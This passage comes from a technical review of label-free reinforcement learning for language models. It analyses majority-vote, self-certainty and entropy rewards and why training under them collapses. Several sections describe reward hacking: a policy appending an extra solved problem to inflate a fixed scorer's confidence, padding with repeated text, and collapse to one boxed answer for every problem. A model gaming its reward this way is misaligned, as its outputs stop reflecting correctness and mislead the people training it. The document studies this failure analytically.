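A vote requires answers that a program can compare, such as numbers. EMPO, the method of *Right Question Is Already Half the Answer* (2025), also covers answers in words. As He and colleagues describe it, EMPO sorts the $G$ responses in a group into clusters with equivalent meanings and rewards each response by the share of the group in its cluster:

$$R_i = \frac{|C(y_i)|}{G}$$

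where $C(y_i)$ is the cluster that contains response $y_i$. Suppose that eight responses to 17 × 6 include four that end in 96, three in 102 and one in 112. The two rewards compare as follows:

| Answer | Responses | Reward from the vote | Advantage | EMPO reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 96 (wrong) | 4 | 1 | +1 | 0.5 | +0.77 |
| 102 (right) | 3 | 0 | −1 | 0.375 | −0.26 |
| 112 (wrong) | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0.125 | −2.32 |

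The vote treats 102 and 112 alike, while EMPO discourages the right answer only mildly because it was nearly as popular as the winning one. *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) similarly criticises the vote for discarding every minority answer, even when the majority reflects a systematic mistake. EMPO retains more information about minority answers, but its reward still depends only on popularity.

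### How an update multiplies the odds

He and colleagues derive what happens when a model repeatedly trains on its own votes. They start from a standard objective, maximising the average reward minus a penalty for moving away from a reference policy. A policy $\pi$ is the set of probabilities a model gives to its possible responses.

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[r(y)] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

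The constant $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Setting the derivative with respect to each probability to zero, while requiring the probabilities to add up to 1, gives the best policy:

$$\pi^{*}(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

where $Z$ makes the total come to 1. With a voting reward, $r(y)$ is 1 for responses that give the majority answer and 0 for the rest. If the majority answer has a share $p$ of the responses before the update and $p'$ after it, then

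$$p' = \frac{p\,e^{1/\beta}}{p\,e^{1/\beta} + 1 - p} \qquad\text{or}\qquad \frac{p'}{1-p'} = e^{1/\beta}\,\frac{p}{1-p}$$

A full update therefore multiplies the odds of the majority answer by $e^{1/\beta}$. The probabilities of all other answers shrink in the same proportion, whether the answer is correct and the second most common or a mistake that occurred once.

Suppose that $\beta$ is 1, so the multiplier is about 2.7. A wrong answer has 40% of the responses, the right one has 35%, and the other 25% are scattered. If each update starts from the result of the one before, the shares change like this:

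| | Wrong majority answer | Right answer | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 40% | 35% | 25% |
| After 1 update | 64% | 21% | 15% |
| After 2 updates | 83% | 10% | 7% |
| After 3 updates | 93% | 4% | 3% |

He et al. call this process sharpening, because it moves probability onto an answer the model already prefers. A lead of five percentage points decided the outcome. If the right answer had started at 40%, it would have risen to 93% in the same way. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) illustrates the harmful case with a common wrong answer whose share of the vote grows from round to round.

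The drift is slower under EMPO. An answer with share $p$ gets a multiplier of $e^{p/\beta}$ before rescaling, so two answers of similar popularity grow at similar rates. With the same starting shares and almost no reward for the scattered answers, the right answer rises to about 38% over the first two updates. It then falls, and after eight updates the wrong answer has about 91% and the right one 9%.

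Latent-GRPO should behave more like majority voting. In the earlier made-up example with five wrong responses and three right ones, its scaled rewards averaged 0.94 for the wrong ones and 0.07 for the right ones. By the same formula, a full update with $\beta = 1$ would multiply the odds of the wrong answer by about 2.4, close to the 2.7 for majority voting.

### The convergence theorem

Real training doesn't complete the full update. It takes one gradient step toward the target and then samples new responses. He and colleagues prove that the majority answer's share still converges to 100% under two assumptions:

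- The majority answer stays the same as at the start of training.
- Its share grows at every step.

In the limit, the model always gives its initial majority answer. The responses that end in that answer keep the same relative probabilities they had before training, so in theory the wording and reasoning could stay varied while the answer becomes fixed.

As stated, the assumption about growth is too weak. A share that went from 40% to 45%, then to 47.5%, and so on in ever smaller steps would grow forever without passing 50%. The proof in the appendix uses a stronger version, in which every step covers at least a fixed fraction $\eta$ of the distance to the full update's target. Once the share is close to 100%, each step then multiplies the remaining gap by at most

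$$1 - \eta\,(1 - e^{-1/\beta})$$

With full updates, $\eta$ is 1 and the multiplier is $e^{-1/\beta}$, the theorem's rate. With $\beta$ at 1 and steps that cover a tenth of the distance, the multiplier is about 0.94, so the process still converges but takes many more steps.

To check the assumptions, He and colleagues trained a model on four MATH-500 problems, one at a time, with 1,024 rollouts per step. The majority answer to each problem started with only 7% to 15% of the responses. Its share rose at each of the first ten steps and reached between 98.5% and 99.8% by step 50, and the majority answer did not change on any of the problems. Training can therefore make an answer nearly universal even if only 7% of responses give it at first, as long as no other answer is more common.

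### Why the reference policy matters

The table above assumes, as He et al. do in their derivation, that each update uses the current model as its reference and so multiplies the odds produced by the previous one. After $k$ full updates, the odds have grown by a factor of $e^{k/\beta}$, which has no upper limit as $k$ increases.

Many training setups instead penalise distance from a fixed copy of the original model. Every update then has the same target, and the model stops changing once it gets there. In the example with $\beta$ at 1, the wrong answer would stay at 64% and the right one at 21%, no matter how long training continued. The theorem's conclusion does not hold for this kind of penalty.

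In practice the difference may be slight, because typical penalties are weak. With *DeepSeekMath*'s coefficient of 0.04, the permitted multiplier is $e^{25}$, or about 72 billion, so the right answer would almost disappear. A penalty strong enough to hold a wrong answer at 64% would also hold a right answer at 64% if it started with the same share.

He et al. tried a penalty coefficient of 0.005, which delayed collapse by only about 40 steps. They attribute the small effect to a conflict between the reward and the penalty, which made training less steady. A simpler explanation is that 0.005 permits a multiplier of $e^{200}$, which is hardly a restriction. Their other runs used no such penalty, so $\beta$ has no direct counterpart in them. In those runs, the learning rate and the clipping of updates presumably determined how fast the odds grew.

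### Rise and fall over long runs

In the long training run described earlier, where a voting reward matched true labels at first and then lost accuracy, He and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on DAPO-17k, a set of maths problems. They tested the model on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and AMC 2023. Its outputs also lost variety faster with the voting reward than with true labels.

The researchers varied the settings to find out whether a poor choice was responsible for the fall in accuracy. Changes to two of them had large effects:

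| Setting | Outcome |
|---|---|
| 8 rollouts per problem | Stable for one pass through the data |
| 16 rollouts | Collapse within 220 steps |
| 32 rollouts | Collapse within 180 steps |
| One update per batch of 64 problems | Most stable |
| 64 small updates per batch | Collapse within 20 steps |

The researchers argue that splitting a batch into many updates is harmful because the model keeps changing while the rewards still come from its older responses. Sampling at a low temperature, which makes responses less random, also caused problems early in training. Combining the most stable settings delayed the collapse to about step 1,000, after roughly four passes through the data.

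The starting model also mattered. Reward accuracy collapsed by step 40 for Llama 3.1 8B and was near zero by step 200 for Qwen2.5-1.5B. It stayed above 80% throughout for a Qwen model of the same size that had been trained on DeepSeek-R1's worked solutions. He and colleagues consider eventual collapse inevitable. The results for this last model don't confirm that, though it might have collapsed in a longer run.

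Collapse under this reward was already known. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* by Shafayat and colleagues (2025), which also rewarded the majority answer, is among the earlier studies that He and colleagues cite as reporting reward hacking and model collapse.

He and colleagues also used the timing of the collapse to predict how much a model would gain from ordinary training with labels. They trained seven models on the voting reward with deliberately unstable settings and recorded the step at which reward accuracy fell below 1%, which ranged from 14 to 195. Models that took longer to collapse tended to gain more from training with labels, and the test used 5.6 times fewer tokens than that training. They say the test requires no labels, but they measure reward accuracy by comparing the rewards with true answers, so a version without labels would need some other sign of collapse.

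### What the theorem leaves unexplained

Sharpening a model's responses toward the initial majority answer on each problem cannot by itself bring accuracy down to zero. If those majority answers never changed, accuracy on the training problems would settle at the accuracy of the initial vote, which is usually higher than the model's average accuracy. When reward accuracy is near zero, almost every response agrees with the vote on its problem and almost every vote is wrong. Many votes that were right at the start must therefore have become wrong during training.

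So the assumption that the majority answer stays the same must be false in these long runs. In the experiments that supported it, the model trained on one problem at a time. A model that trains on thousands of problems uses the same weights for all of them, so an update that strengthens a wrong answer to one problem can change the answers to others. These changes can also be improvements. When Zuo and colleagues' model became more accurate than its original majority vote, some of its majority answers must have gone from wrong to right.

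In another experiment, He and colleagues sampled eight responses to each of 1,024 problems, took one vote per problem, and made 1,024 updates without sampling or voting again. The voting reward reached its maximum, while accuracy on all three benchmarks fell to zero. This was an extreme test, since the responses soon became out of date, but it shows that a model can collapse even if its pseudo-labels never change. How far the damage spreads also depends on the number of training problems, which a later section covers.

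### Sampling error and wrong majorities

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish two reasons a majority vote can be wrong. (They are a different group from the one behind *Right Makes Might*.) One is sampling error, where the model usually gives the right answer but a wrong one happens to win the vote in a particular set of samples. The other is a wrong population majority, where the answer the model would give most often over unlimited samples is wrong.

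Their analysis covers questions with two possible answers. Let $\rho$ be the probability that a response is right and $m$ the number of responses in the vote. The probability $V$ that the vote differs from the population majority satisfies

$$V \le e^{-2m(\rho - 1/2)^2}$$

so sampling error shrinks exponentially as the group grows. The probability that the vote is wrong is $V$ if the population majority is right and $1 - V$ if it is wrong. The exact probabilities for two cases are:

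| Responses in the vote | Vote wrong when 60% of responses are right | Vote wrong when 40% are right |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 32% | 68% |
| 15 | 21% | 79% |
| 65 | 5% | 95% |

Sampling a larger group of responses makes a wrong majority vote much rarer when 60% of responses are right, but nearly certain when only 40% are.

Wang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct on AMC using majority votes over 16, 32 and 64 responses. Larger groups of responses gave steadier pseudo-labels and steadier improvement. In He and colleagues' runs, training with larger groups collapsed sooner. The experiments differ in many ways, but both results make sense if the majority answer was right more often in Wang and colleagues' experiment. When the model's most common answer is wrong, the right answer will sometimes win the vote in a small group by chance, and rewarding it slows the drift toward the wrong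 one.

Small groups may also slow the drift because they are more often unanimous, and a unanimous group gives the model no training signal. When 95% of responses already give the same answer, a group of eight is unanimous about 66% of the time. A group of 32 is unanimous only 19% of the time, so it usually still pushes the remaining 5% toward the majority. This follows from the GRPO formula, but neither research group tested it.

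### Models that are usually wrong

Wrong majorities should be most common in weak models. Roy, Hajimirsadeghi and colleagues tested this in *You Need Reasoning to Learn Reasoning* (2025) by training Qwen2.5 models of four sizes with a voting reward and with true labels. Their accuracy on MATH-500 was:

| Model | Before training | Voting reward | True labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 23.4% | 0.0% | 33.8% |
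| 1.5B | 3.8% | 53.6% | 57.4% |
| 3B | 54.2% | 63.8% | 64.4% |
| 7B | 58.2% | 73.6% | 73.8% |

Training on the majority vote worked nearly as well as training on labels for the three larger models. The smallest model learned from labels, but its performance collapsed completely when it trained on the vote. Roy and colleagues found that early in training, its groups often contained no correct response, so the majority answer had to be wrong and the only correct rewards were lucky hits. The collapse was less severe when they trained the model only on easier problems.

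In these experiments, the 1.5B model started at 3.8% on MATH-500 but 55.3% on GSM8K's grade-school problems, so it probably failed on MATH-500 largely because of how it presented its answers. If so, much of its 50-point gain came from fixing the presentation. The smallest model scored exactly 26.38% on GSM8K both before and after training with majority voting, which is surprising for a model that had collapsed elsewhere.

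Wang and colleagues tracked one such failure by training Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on the 30 problems of AIME 2025, where its majority votes were almost always wrong. The average share of responses that gave the majority answer rose steadily to nearly 100%, while accuracy fell from 0.8% to zero. Because accuracy was already so low, its fall is less informative than the rise in agreement, which happened with almost no correct pseudo-labels.

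The same model started with a higher score on the mathematics questions of MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark, but fell from 39.5% to 10.9% after training with TTRL. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct improved from 72.4% to 76.1%. Wang and colleagues reported scores from the final checkpoint of each run instead of the best one, because someone without labels would not know when to stop training.

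## Rewarding confidence: self-certainty and entropy

A confidence reward uses the model's next-token probabilities, so unlike a vote, it does not need answers that a program can compare. It can score an essay or a computer program as easily as a numerical answer. Confidence rewards rely on the observation that a model tends to spread its probability over more tokens when it lacks the knowledge to answer.

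### Ways to score confidence

Let $p_t$ be the model's probabilities for the token at position $t$, over a vocabulary of $V$ tokens. Let $y_t$ be the token it wrote there, and $T$ the length of the response. Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, introduced Intuitor, a method that trains with GRPO on a reward called self-certainty. This is the average KL divergence between $p_t$ and the uniform distribution $U$, which gives every token the same probability:

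$$r_{\text{certainty}} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} D_{\text{KL}}(U \,\|\, p_t) = -\frac{1}{TV}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{j=1}^{V}\log\left(V\,p_t(j)\right)$$

Self-certainty is zero when the model has no preference among tokens, and it has no upper limit. Another common reward is negative token entropy. Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is, so this reward is highest, at zero, when the model is sure of every token:

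$$r_{\text{entropy}} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{j=1}^{V} p_t(j)\log p_t(j)$$

Both formulas use the whole distribution. The sequence log-probability and the raw sequence probability use only the tokens that the model wrote:

$$r_{\text{log}} = \sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p_t(y_t) \qquad\qquad r_{\text{prob}} = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p_t(y_t)$$

Dividing $r_{\text{log}}$ by $T$ gives the average log-probability, which He and colleagues call "trajectory-level entropy".

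These measures can disagree about which prediction is more confident. With a vocabulary of four tokens, two invented predictions compare as follows:

| Probabilities | Self-certainty | Negative entropy | Log-probability of the likeliest token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90, 0.033, 0.033, 0.033 | 1.19 | −0.43 | −0.11 |
| 0.49, 0.49, 0.01, 0.01 | 1.27 | −0.79 | −0.71 |

The second prediction is split evenly between two tokens, yet it has the higher self-certainty because the formula gives every token in the vocabulary equal weight and the second prediction comes closer to ruling out the other two. A real vocabulary has tens of thousands of tokens or more, so self-certainty depends largely on how close to zero the model puts the probabilities of tokens it would almost never write. The sharpening derivation from the previous section therefore does not apply directly to self-certainty. He and colleagues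 acknowledge this and expect self-certainty to concentrate the model's probabilities in another way.

### Training with self-certainty

Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models on the 7,500 training problems of MATH, with seven responses per problem. One pass through the problems took 58 updates. For the 3-billion-parameter model, they compared self-certainty with true labels and with a majority vote. They also tested it on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, and CRUXEval, which asks what a short program will output:

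| Reward | GSM8K | MATH-500 | LiveCodeBench | CRUXEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 67.3% | 54.4% | 9.3% | 23.6% |
| True labels | 82.6% | 63.6% | 8.5% | 34.1% |
| Majority vote | 82.0% | 63.6% | 8.6% | 29.9% |
| Self-certainty | 79.2% | 61.2% | 15.3% | 41.6% |

In mathematics, the model trained on self-certainty scored within about three points of the model trained on true labels. It reached 81.1% on GSM8K and 61.8% on MATH-500 after ten updates, and the remaining 48 updates raised neither score. The model trained on labels was behind after ten updates but kept improving.

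A gain after only ten updates probably comes more from how the model presents its answers than from what it can work out. The 1.5-billion-parameter model is a clearer case. It started at 0.2% on GSM8K because it responded to chat-style prompts with repetitive nonsense, and it finished at 71.1%, compared with 74.7% when trained with labels. The reward does have to be sensible, though, because the 3B model got much worse when Zhao and colleagues gave it random rewards of 0 or 1.

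The programming results are more surprising, since the model had trained only on mathematics. Zhao and colleagues found that it had begun to reason in words before writing code. Their sample outputs suggest that it also solved more problems simply because it attempted more of them. The model trained on labels returned the empty template from the prompt for one problem and replied that it could not help with another. The base model also returned the empty template in one example, and it was still doing so 20 updates into training with self-certainty.

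The improvement on LiveCodeBench also depended on the KL penalty. Without it, the score was 8.1%, lower than before training, while the CRUXEval score was still 39.0%. Each setting seems to have had a single run, so some of these differences could be noise.

Self-certainty also worked with larger models, but only after changes to the prompt, the learning rate and the number of responses per problem. With these changes, the 7B model's score on MATH-500 rose from 63.6% to 75.0%, the same as with labels, and the 14B model's score rose from 67.4% to 77.0%, compared with 75.8% with labels.

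### An exploited fixed scorer

In Intuitor, the policy being trained computes the self-certainty of its own responses. Zhao and colleagues also tested using a fixed copy of the base model to compute it. With this fixed scorer, the policy learned around the 100th update to raise its score by adding another, already solved problem after its answer. Responses suddenly became much longer and accuracy collapsed. Training stayed stable when the scorer changed along with the policy.

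Adding an easy problem raises the score because self-certainty is an average over tokens. If the solution to the real problem averages 15 and the solution to an easy extra problem of the same length averages 21, the combined response scores 18. With a fixed scorer, the extra problem raises the score by the same amount however often the policy uses it. If the scorer is updated, the policy's confidence in its answers to real problems also rises, so the easy problem may raise the average less. This explanation is an inference, because the experiment did not measure the scores of the two parts separately.

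Zhao and colleagues' experiments with larger models cast doubt on their conclusion that updating the scorer prevents this kind of exploitation. Even before training, the 7B model tended to solve the given problem and then start an unrelated one. This became more common during training with the original settings, even though the scorer was being updated. The 3B model's prompt included an instruction to stop immediately after the boxed answer, which may have helped suppress the same behaviour.

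Keeping a fixed copy helped preserve the accuracy of the label-trained probes described earlier, but it has a different effect here. Letting gradients flow through the score is risky in both cases. When Zhao and colleagues maximised self-certainty directly, by adjusting the weights to increase it on responses already sampled, accuracy rose briefly and then collapsed.

As further evidence against exploitation, they report that after training, correct answers to MATH-500 had higher self-certainty than incorrect ones, and that the difference was clearer than in a model trained on labels. But that comparison pools easy and hard problems, as CLUE's classification scores did, so it does not show that self-certainty can separate good and bad responses to the same problem.

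### Shorter answers and repeated text

He and colleagues compared five intrinsic rewards by training Qwen3-1.7B-Base on DAPO-17k, with separately tuned settings for each reward. The rewards failed in three ways:

| Reward | What happened during training |
|---|---|
| Majority vote | Gradual decline |
| Self-certainty | Gradual decline |
| Raw probability | Answers became ever shorter |
| Average log-probability | Responses filled with repeated text |
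| Negative token entropy | Responses filled with repeated text |

Raw probability favours short answers because each extra token multiplies it by a number below 1. If each token has a probability of 0.9, a 10-token response has a probability of about 0.35 and a 100-token response about 0.00003. In a group of one 10-token response and seven 100-token responses, the short one gets an advantage of about +2.65 and the others about −0.38 each, even if the short one is a wild guess.

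Averages over tokens have the opposite weakness. Once a model has repeated a sentence a few times, it can predict the next repetition almost perfectly. If a 50-token answer has an average entropy of 0.6 and the model adds 50 repeated tokens with almost no entropy, the average drops to 0.3. The table shows the effect of such padding on each reward, with probabilities of 0.9 for ordinary tokens and 0.999 for repeated ones:

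| Reward | 10-token answer | 50-token answer | 50-token answer plus 50 repeated tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw probability | 0.35 | 0.005 | 0.005 |
| Sequence log-probability | −1.05 | −5.3 | −5.3 |
| Average log-probability | −0.105 | −0.105 | −0.053 |
| Negative token entropy | −0.6 | −0.6 | −0.3 |

He and colleagues suggest that averaging would probably reduce the length problem of raw probability. It would, but the average log-probability led to repetition when they tested it as one of the five rewards in their comparison. Zhao and colleagues also had trouble with both rewards. Training on the summed log-probability quickly made a model's responses shorter and less accurate, while training on the average encouraged responses that were too long.

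They also tested negative entropy on the 1.5B model, which already tended to repeat itself. After a few updates, it produced the same character over and over, whatever the prompt. (The formula in their appendix has the wrong sign and would reward high entropy as printed, but the result fits the reward described in the text.) The 3B model lasted longer. Over two passes through the data, negative entropy and self-certainty reached similar peaks, but accuracy then declined steadily under negative entropy and held up under self-certainty.

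Self-certainty is also an average, so it should have some of the same weakness, and the exploited fixed scorer shows that it does. It is less clear why it failed more slowly than entropy. He and colleagues describe it as less aggressive than directly maximising probability. In their tuning experiments, training on raw probability or either entropy reward collapsed early when they sampled 16 or more responses per problem, but this made little difference to training on self-certainty. Accuracy also barely improved in the self-certainty runs, so the reward may have been stable partly because it changed the model's answers so little.

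Better settings delayed the other failures but did not prevent them. Sampling at a higher temperature let the entropy and raw-probability runs last longer before they failed. With self-certainty, the same temperature prevented the model from settling on answers at all and reduced its accuracy.

### Confidently wrong answers

A model trained on confidence can also get worse while still writing normal responses of reasonable length. To see how, He and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on 25 randomly chosen MATH-500 problems, with a separate run for each problem. Each run lasted 100 epochs, with eight responses per step and the average log-probability as the reward. They tracked whether the model's greedy answer, produced by always picking the most likely next token, was correct.

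On 22 of the 25 problems, the greedy answer stayed correct or stayed wrong, and in both cases the model became more certain of it. The other three answers changed. With so few problems, the true share that would change could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 31%, but most answers clearly kept their initial result.

The three exceptions show that the direction of change depends on how often the highest-reward response is correct. On two of the problems, the greedy answer was wrong at first, but the highest-reward response was usually correct, and training moved the model to the correct answer. On the third, the greedy answer was correct at first, but the highest-reward response alternated between correct and wrong, and the model ended up wrong.

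A confidently wrong answer is therefore best defined as a wrong answer that the model gives higher confidence than its correct ones. It doesn't have to be the most common answer. Here is an invented group of four responses, scored by average log-probability:

| Answer | Reward | Advantage | Advantage with labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | −0.10 | +1.63 | −1.73 |
| Right | −0.20 | 0 | +0.58 |
| Right | −0.25 | −0.82 | +0.58 |
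| Right | −0.25 | −0.82 | +0.58 |

A majority vote would choose the correct answer for this group. The confidence reward instead reinforces the one wrong response, perhaps because it contains a familiar but mistaken shortcut that is easy to predict word by word.

More training does not remove such an answer, because the reward does not depend on whether the answer is true. Each update makes the wrong response more likely and usually raises its score further, while correct responses become rare. Once only 1% of responses are correct, a group of eight contains a correct one about 8% of the time. Training with labels would give that lone response an advantage of +2.65 and could still recover. A confidence reward will probably discourage the correct response, since by then the model is much more confident in the wrong answer.

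Training also continues to change the model when all its responses give the same answer. As with Latent-GRPO, small differences between these responses still produce full-sized advantages, so the model keeps moving toward the wording it can predict most easily. This may be how a run that starts by strengthening answers ends with short or repetitive responses.

### Weak base models

Confidence is a useful guide only if the model knows enough for its confidence to track correctness. Zhao and colleagues state this assumption and report a case where it failed. The base version of Llama 3.2 3B scored near zero on MATH, and training with self-certainty did not raise its accuracy, probably because the model had not learned to handle chat-style prompts. The instruction-tuned version improved from 43.6% to 47.6%, compared with 49.4% when trained with labels.

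Roy and colleagues, whose tests of voting on weak models appear in the previous section, trained the same four Qwen2.5 models with self-certainty:

| Model | MATH-500 before | Self-certainty | True labels | GSM8K before | Self-certainty | True labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 23.4% | 20.8% | 33.8% | 26.4% | 0.7% | 25.1% |
| 1.5B | 3.8% | 47.0% | 57.4% | 55.3% | 44.6% | 58.9% |
| 3B | 54.2% | 59.6% | 64.4% | 73.3% | 26.6% | 66.5% |
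| 7B | 58.2% | 72.2% | 73.8% | 81.5% | 78.2% | 85.7% |

On MATH-500, training with self-certainty as the reward improved the three larger models but made the smallest slightly worse, even though the smallest could learn from labels. The voting reward harmed the smallest model more, reducing its score to zero.

The GSM8K results are harder to explain. Accuracy fell at every size, whereas Zhao and colleagues report large gains on GSM8K for the 1.5B, 3B and 7B models. The 3B model may have stopped giving its answers in a form that the grader recognised, or carried on writing after the answer, since it is unlikely to have lost the ability to do grade-school arithmetic while getting better at competition problems. If so, differences between the two groups' prompts and graders could explain much of the disagreement. Either way, GSM8K accuracy after training with self-certainty seems fragile.

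Roy and colleagues also looked at whether weak models fail because they reason too briefly. The 7B model's responses grew longer during training, while the smallest model's did not. But the 0.5B and 1.5B models wrote responses of similar length with very different results, so length alone cannot explain the difference.

A larger model isn't necessarily safer to train this way. In experiments with a voting reward, He and colleagues found that Qwen3-1.7B stayed stable much longer than Qwen3-4B, and that a 3B model from the Llama family stayed stable about 40 steps longer than the 8B version. They suggest that larger models fit noisy rewards faster. Stability also depends on the learning rate. Zhao and colleagues' 7B model improved briefly and then declined when trained with a learning rate of $3 \times 10^{-6}$, but it didn't collapse at $10^{-6}$.

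### Rewards that correct for length

Newer rewards try to keep the advantages of confidence scores while making them harder to exploit. Wen, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Verifier-Free RL for LLMs via Intrinsic Gradient-Norm Reward*, propose one called VIGOR. (They are a different group from the one behind Internal Coherence Maximization.) For each response, VIGOR computes how strongly the model's weights would change if it trained on that response as an example to imitate. This is the gradient of the average negative log-probability:

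$$g = \nabla_\theta\left[-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p_t(y_t)\right] \qquad\qquad S = -\sqrt{T}\,\|g\|$$

A response with a smaller gradient gets a higher score $S$. The weights do not change at this step, and training treats the score as a plain number.

VIGOR is closely related to confidence. For a single token, the gradient with respect to the logits is $p_t$ minus the one-hot vector for the written token. With a two-token vocabulary, the gradient's length is 0.014 if the written token had a probability of 0.99 and 0.71 if it had a probability of 0.5. A response made of high-probability tokens therefore tends to have a small gradient.

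The factor $\sqrt{T}$ corrects a bias toward long responses. Gradients from different tokens partly cancel when averaged, so longer responses have smaller gradients whether or not they are better. In measurements by Wen and colleagues, the average gradient size was about 180 for responses of 250 tokens and 90 for responses of 1,000. Multiplying by $\sqrt{T}$ brings both to about 2,850. Without the correction, responses grew much longer during training and accuracy collapsed.

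The correction suits ordinary text, where token gradients have a typical size, but it is too small for text that the model predicts almost perfectly. Adding 50 tokens with almost no gradient to a 50-token answer halves $\|g\|$, while $\sqrt{T}$ grows only by a factor of 1.41, so the product still falls by 29%. Under this formula, repetition should therefore still raise the reward, though less than it does with average entropy.

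VIGOR also replaces the scores in each group with their ranks, spaced evenly from −1 for the worst to +1 for the best. This stops one extreme score from dominating and makes groups comparable across prompts. But a group of eight distinct scores then always gets the same set of advantages, from −1.53 to +1.53, so VIGOR amplifies small differences, as Latent-GRPO does.

Wen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models on MATH and averaged their accuracy over three mathematics benchmarks and two programming ones:

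| Model | Reward | Mathematics | Programming | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | None (before training) | 48.3% | 17.0% | 36.9% |
| 3B | True labels | 59.2% | 22.7% | 38.2% |
| 3B | Self-certainty | 57.1% | 26.8% | 24.5% |
| 3B | VIGOR | 59.1% | 28.0% | 32.7% |
| 7B | None (before training) | 42.6% | 9.7% | 47.2% |
| 7B | True labels | 67.1% | 31.5% | 43.2% |
| 7B | Self-certainty | 66.5% | 38.5% | 43.0% |
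| 7B | VIGOR | 69.8% | 40.4% | 43.1% |

VIGOR beat self-certainty on both averages at both sizes, by one to three points. For the 7B model, most of the 3.3-point lead in mathematics came from AMC, while the two rewards tied on MATH-500. The programming scores support Zhao and colleagues' finding that confidence-like rewards transfer better to code than labels do. On MMLU-Pro, a general benchmark, the 3B model lost 12 points with self-certainty and four with VIGOR, a decline that the other averages don't reflect.

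A more direct way to discourage padding is to subtract a penalty of $\lambda$ per token from the entropy reward. For an answer of $n$ tokens with average entropy $h$, the first repeated token raises the reward by about $h/n$, so a penalty larger than that removes the incentive. With $h$ at 0.6, the threshold is 0.012 for a 50-token answer and 0.0012 for a 500-token one, so no single penalty suits both. With a penalty below 0.012, padding would still raise the reward for the shorter answer. A penalty of 0.012 would subtract 6 points from the longer answer's reward, ten times what it could gain by reducing its entropy to zero, so training would push the model toward short answers again.

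RLSF, a method from He and colleagues, measures confidence only in the final answer, where it averages the gap between the probabilities of the two most likely tokens. Repeated text in the reasoning therefore cannot dilute the average. A confidently wrong answer still earns a high reward, as it does with VIGOR and with a length penalty, because these corrections change how the reward treats length and wording without adding information about which answer is right.

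## Training-set size and collapse to a single answer

A voting reward can be harmless on a small set of problems and ruinous on a larger one. He and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on random subsets of DAPO-17k. Every run had 600 updates with 32 problems per update, so only the number of different problems varied:

| Training problems | Average visits to each problem | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 600 | Stable |
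| 128 | 150 | Stable |
| 512 | 38 | Collapse |
| 2,048 | 9 | Collapse |
| 8,192 | 2 | Collapse |
| 16,384 | 1 | Collapse |

The three smallest training-set sizes were each tested with three random seeds. None of the three runs on 32 problems collapsed, while all three runs on 512 did. With 32 problems, the model soon gave nearly the same answer in every response to a given problem, yet the true reward stayed high. Heavy training on each problem cannot be the cause of the collapse, because the stable runs trained on each problem the most.

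In a separate comparison of four maths datasets, the model also collapsed on the two largest, with about 40,000 and 56,000 problems, but not on those with 8,000 and 17,000. Each run made one pass through its data at 64 problems per update, so the smallest dataset gave about 125 updates and the largest 875. Longer training could therefore explain the difference, but the experiment that used 600 updates for every run rules that out.

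He et al. attribute the stability of training on small sets to localised overfitting. They argue that a model can memorise 32 answers through small changes that don't affect its other behaviour, while thousands of problems force changes that affect everything. After 600 updates, the KL divergence from the starting model was 0.057 with 32 problems and about twice that with 512.

This is fairly weak evidence. The divergence is an average over the training problems, so it does not show how much the model changed on other inputs. GRPO also stops changing the model once all the responses to a problem agree, which could keep the divergence low without any special kind of overfitting.

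### Stable training on small test sets

Benchmarks are often small enough to fall in the stable range. When He and colleagues trained the same model on the 40 problems of AMC 2023, the voting reward and the true reward both rose and then levelled off. Accuracy improved on AMC and on AIME 2024, which was not in the training data. In a run on DAPO-17k with the same batch size, performance rose and then fell.

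Training on a small set can still fail. The failed AIME 2025 run by Wang and colleagues, described earlier, had only 30 problems, but its votes were almost always wrong, so sharpening the model's answers to each problem separately was enough to ruin the run.

Some models lose little when trained on fewer problems. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) trained models with true labels on as few as eight problems. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B gained about 30 points on MATH-500 before its training reward levelled off. At the same step, a run on 2,048 problems was no better on average across the maths benchmarks. But Llama models needed at least 512 problems to improve much beyond their training data, and the voting reward failed for Qwen3-1.7B-Base at that size. A size limit may therefore protect some models from collapse only by preventing them from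 learning much.

### One answer for every problem

Sharpening each problem toward its own majority answer does not explain why the number of problems should matter, but the outputs of collapsed models offer a clue. Rahman and colleagues found that after 846 steps with a voting reward, Qwen2.5-3B answered 0 to unrelated science problems, even where its written reasoning had reached the right answer. *Co-rewarding* (2025) describes the same behaviour in mathematics, with correct steps followed by a boxed 0. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) earlier reported a model giving one answer to every problem.

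A model that gives the same answer to every problem earns the maximum voting reward because every group of answers is unanimous. Giving a single answer also explains the near-zero reward accuracy in collapsed runs. If a model always answers 0, the reward is correct only on problems whose answer is 0.

*Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (Ding, 2026) proposes a mechanism for this collapse and derives how the collapse depends on the number of problems. It is a single-author preprint, and its experiments use simulations and a very small network, not a large language model.

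The model uses the same weights for every problem. Some changes to the weights affect only one problem, but others shift many answers the same way, for instance by strengthening a preference for a particular number or format. Training on each problem's votes changes these shared weights, so a bias that helps the answers to one problem agree can spread to all the others.

### When a shared push grows

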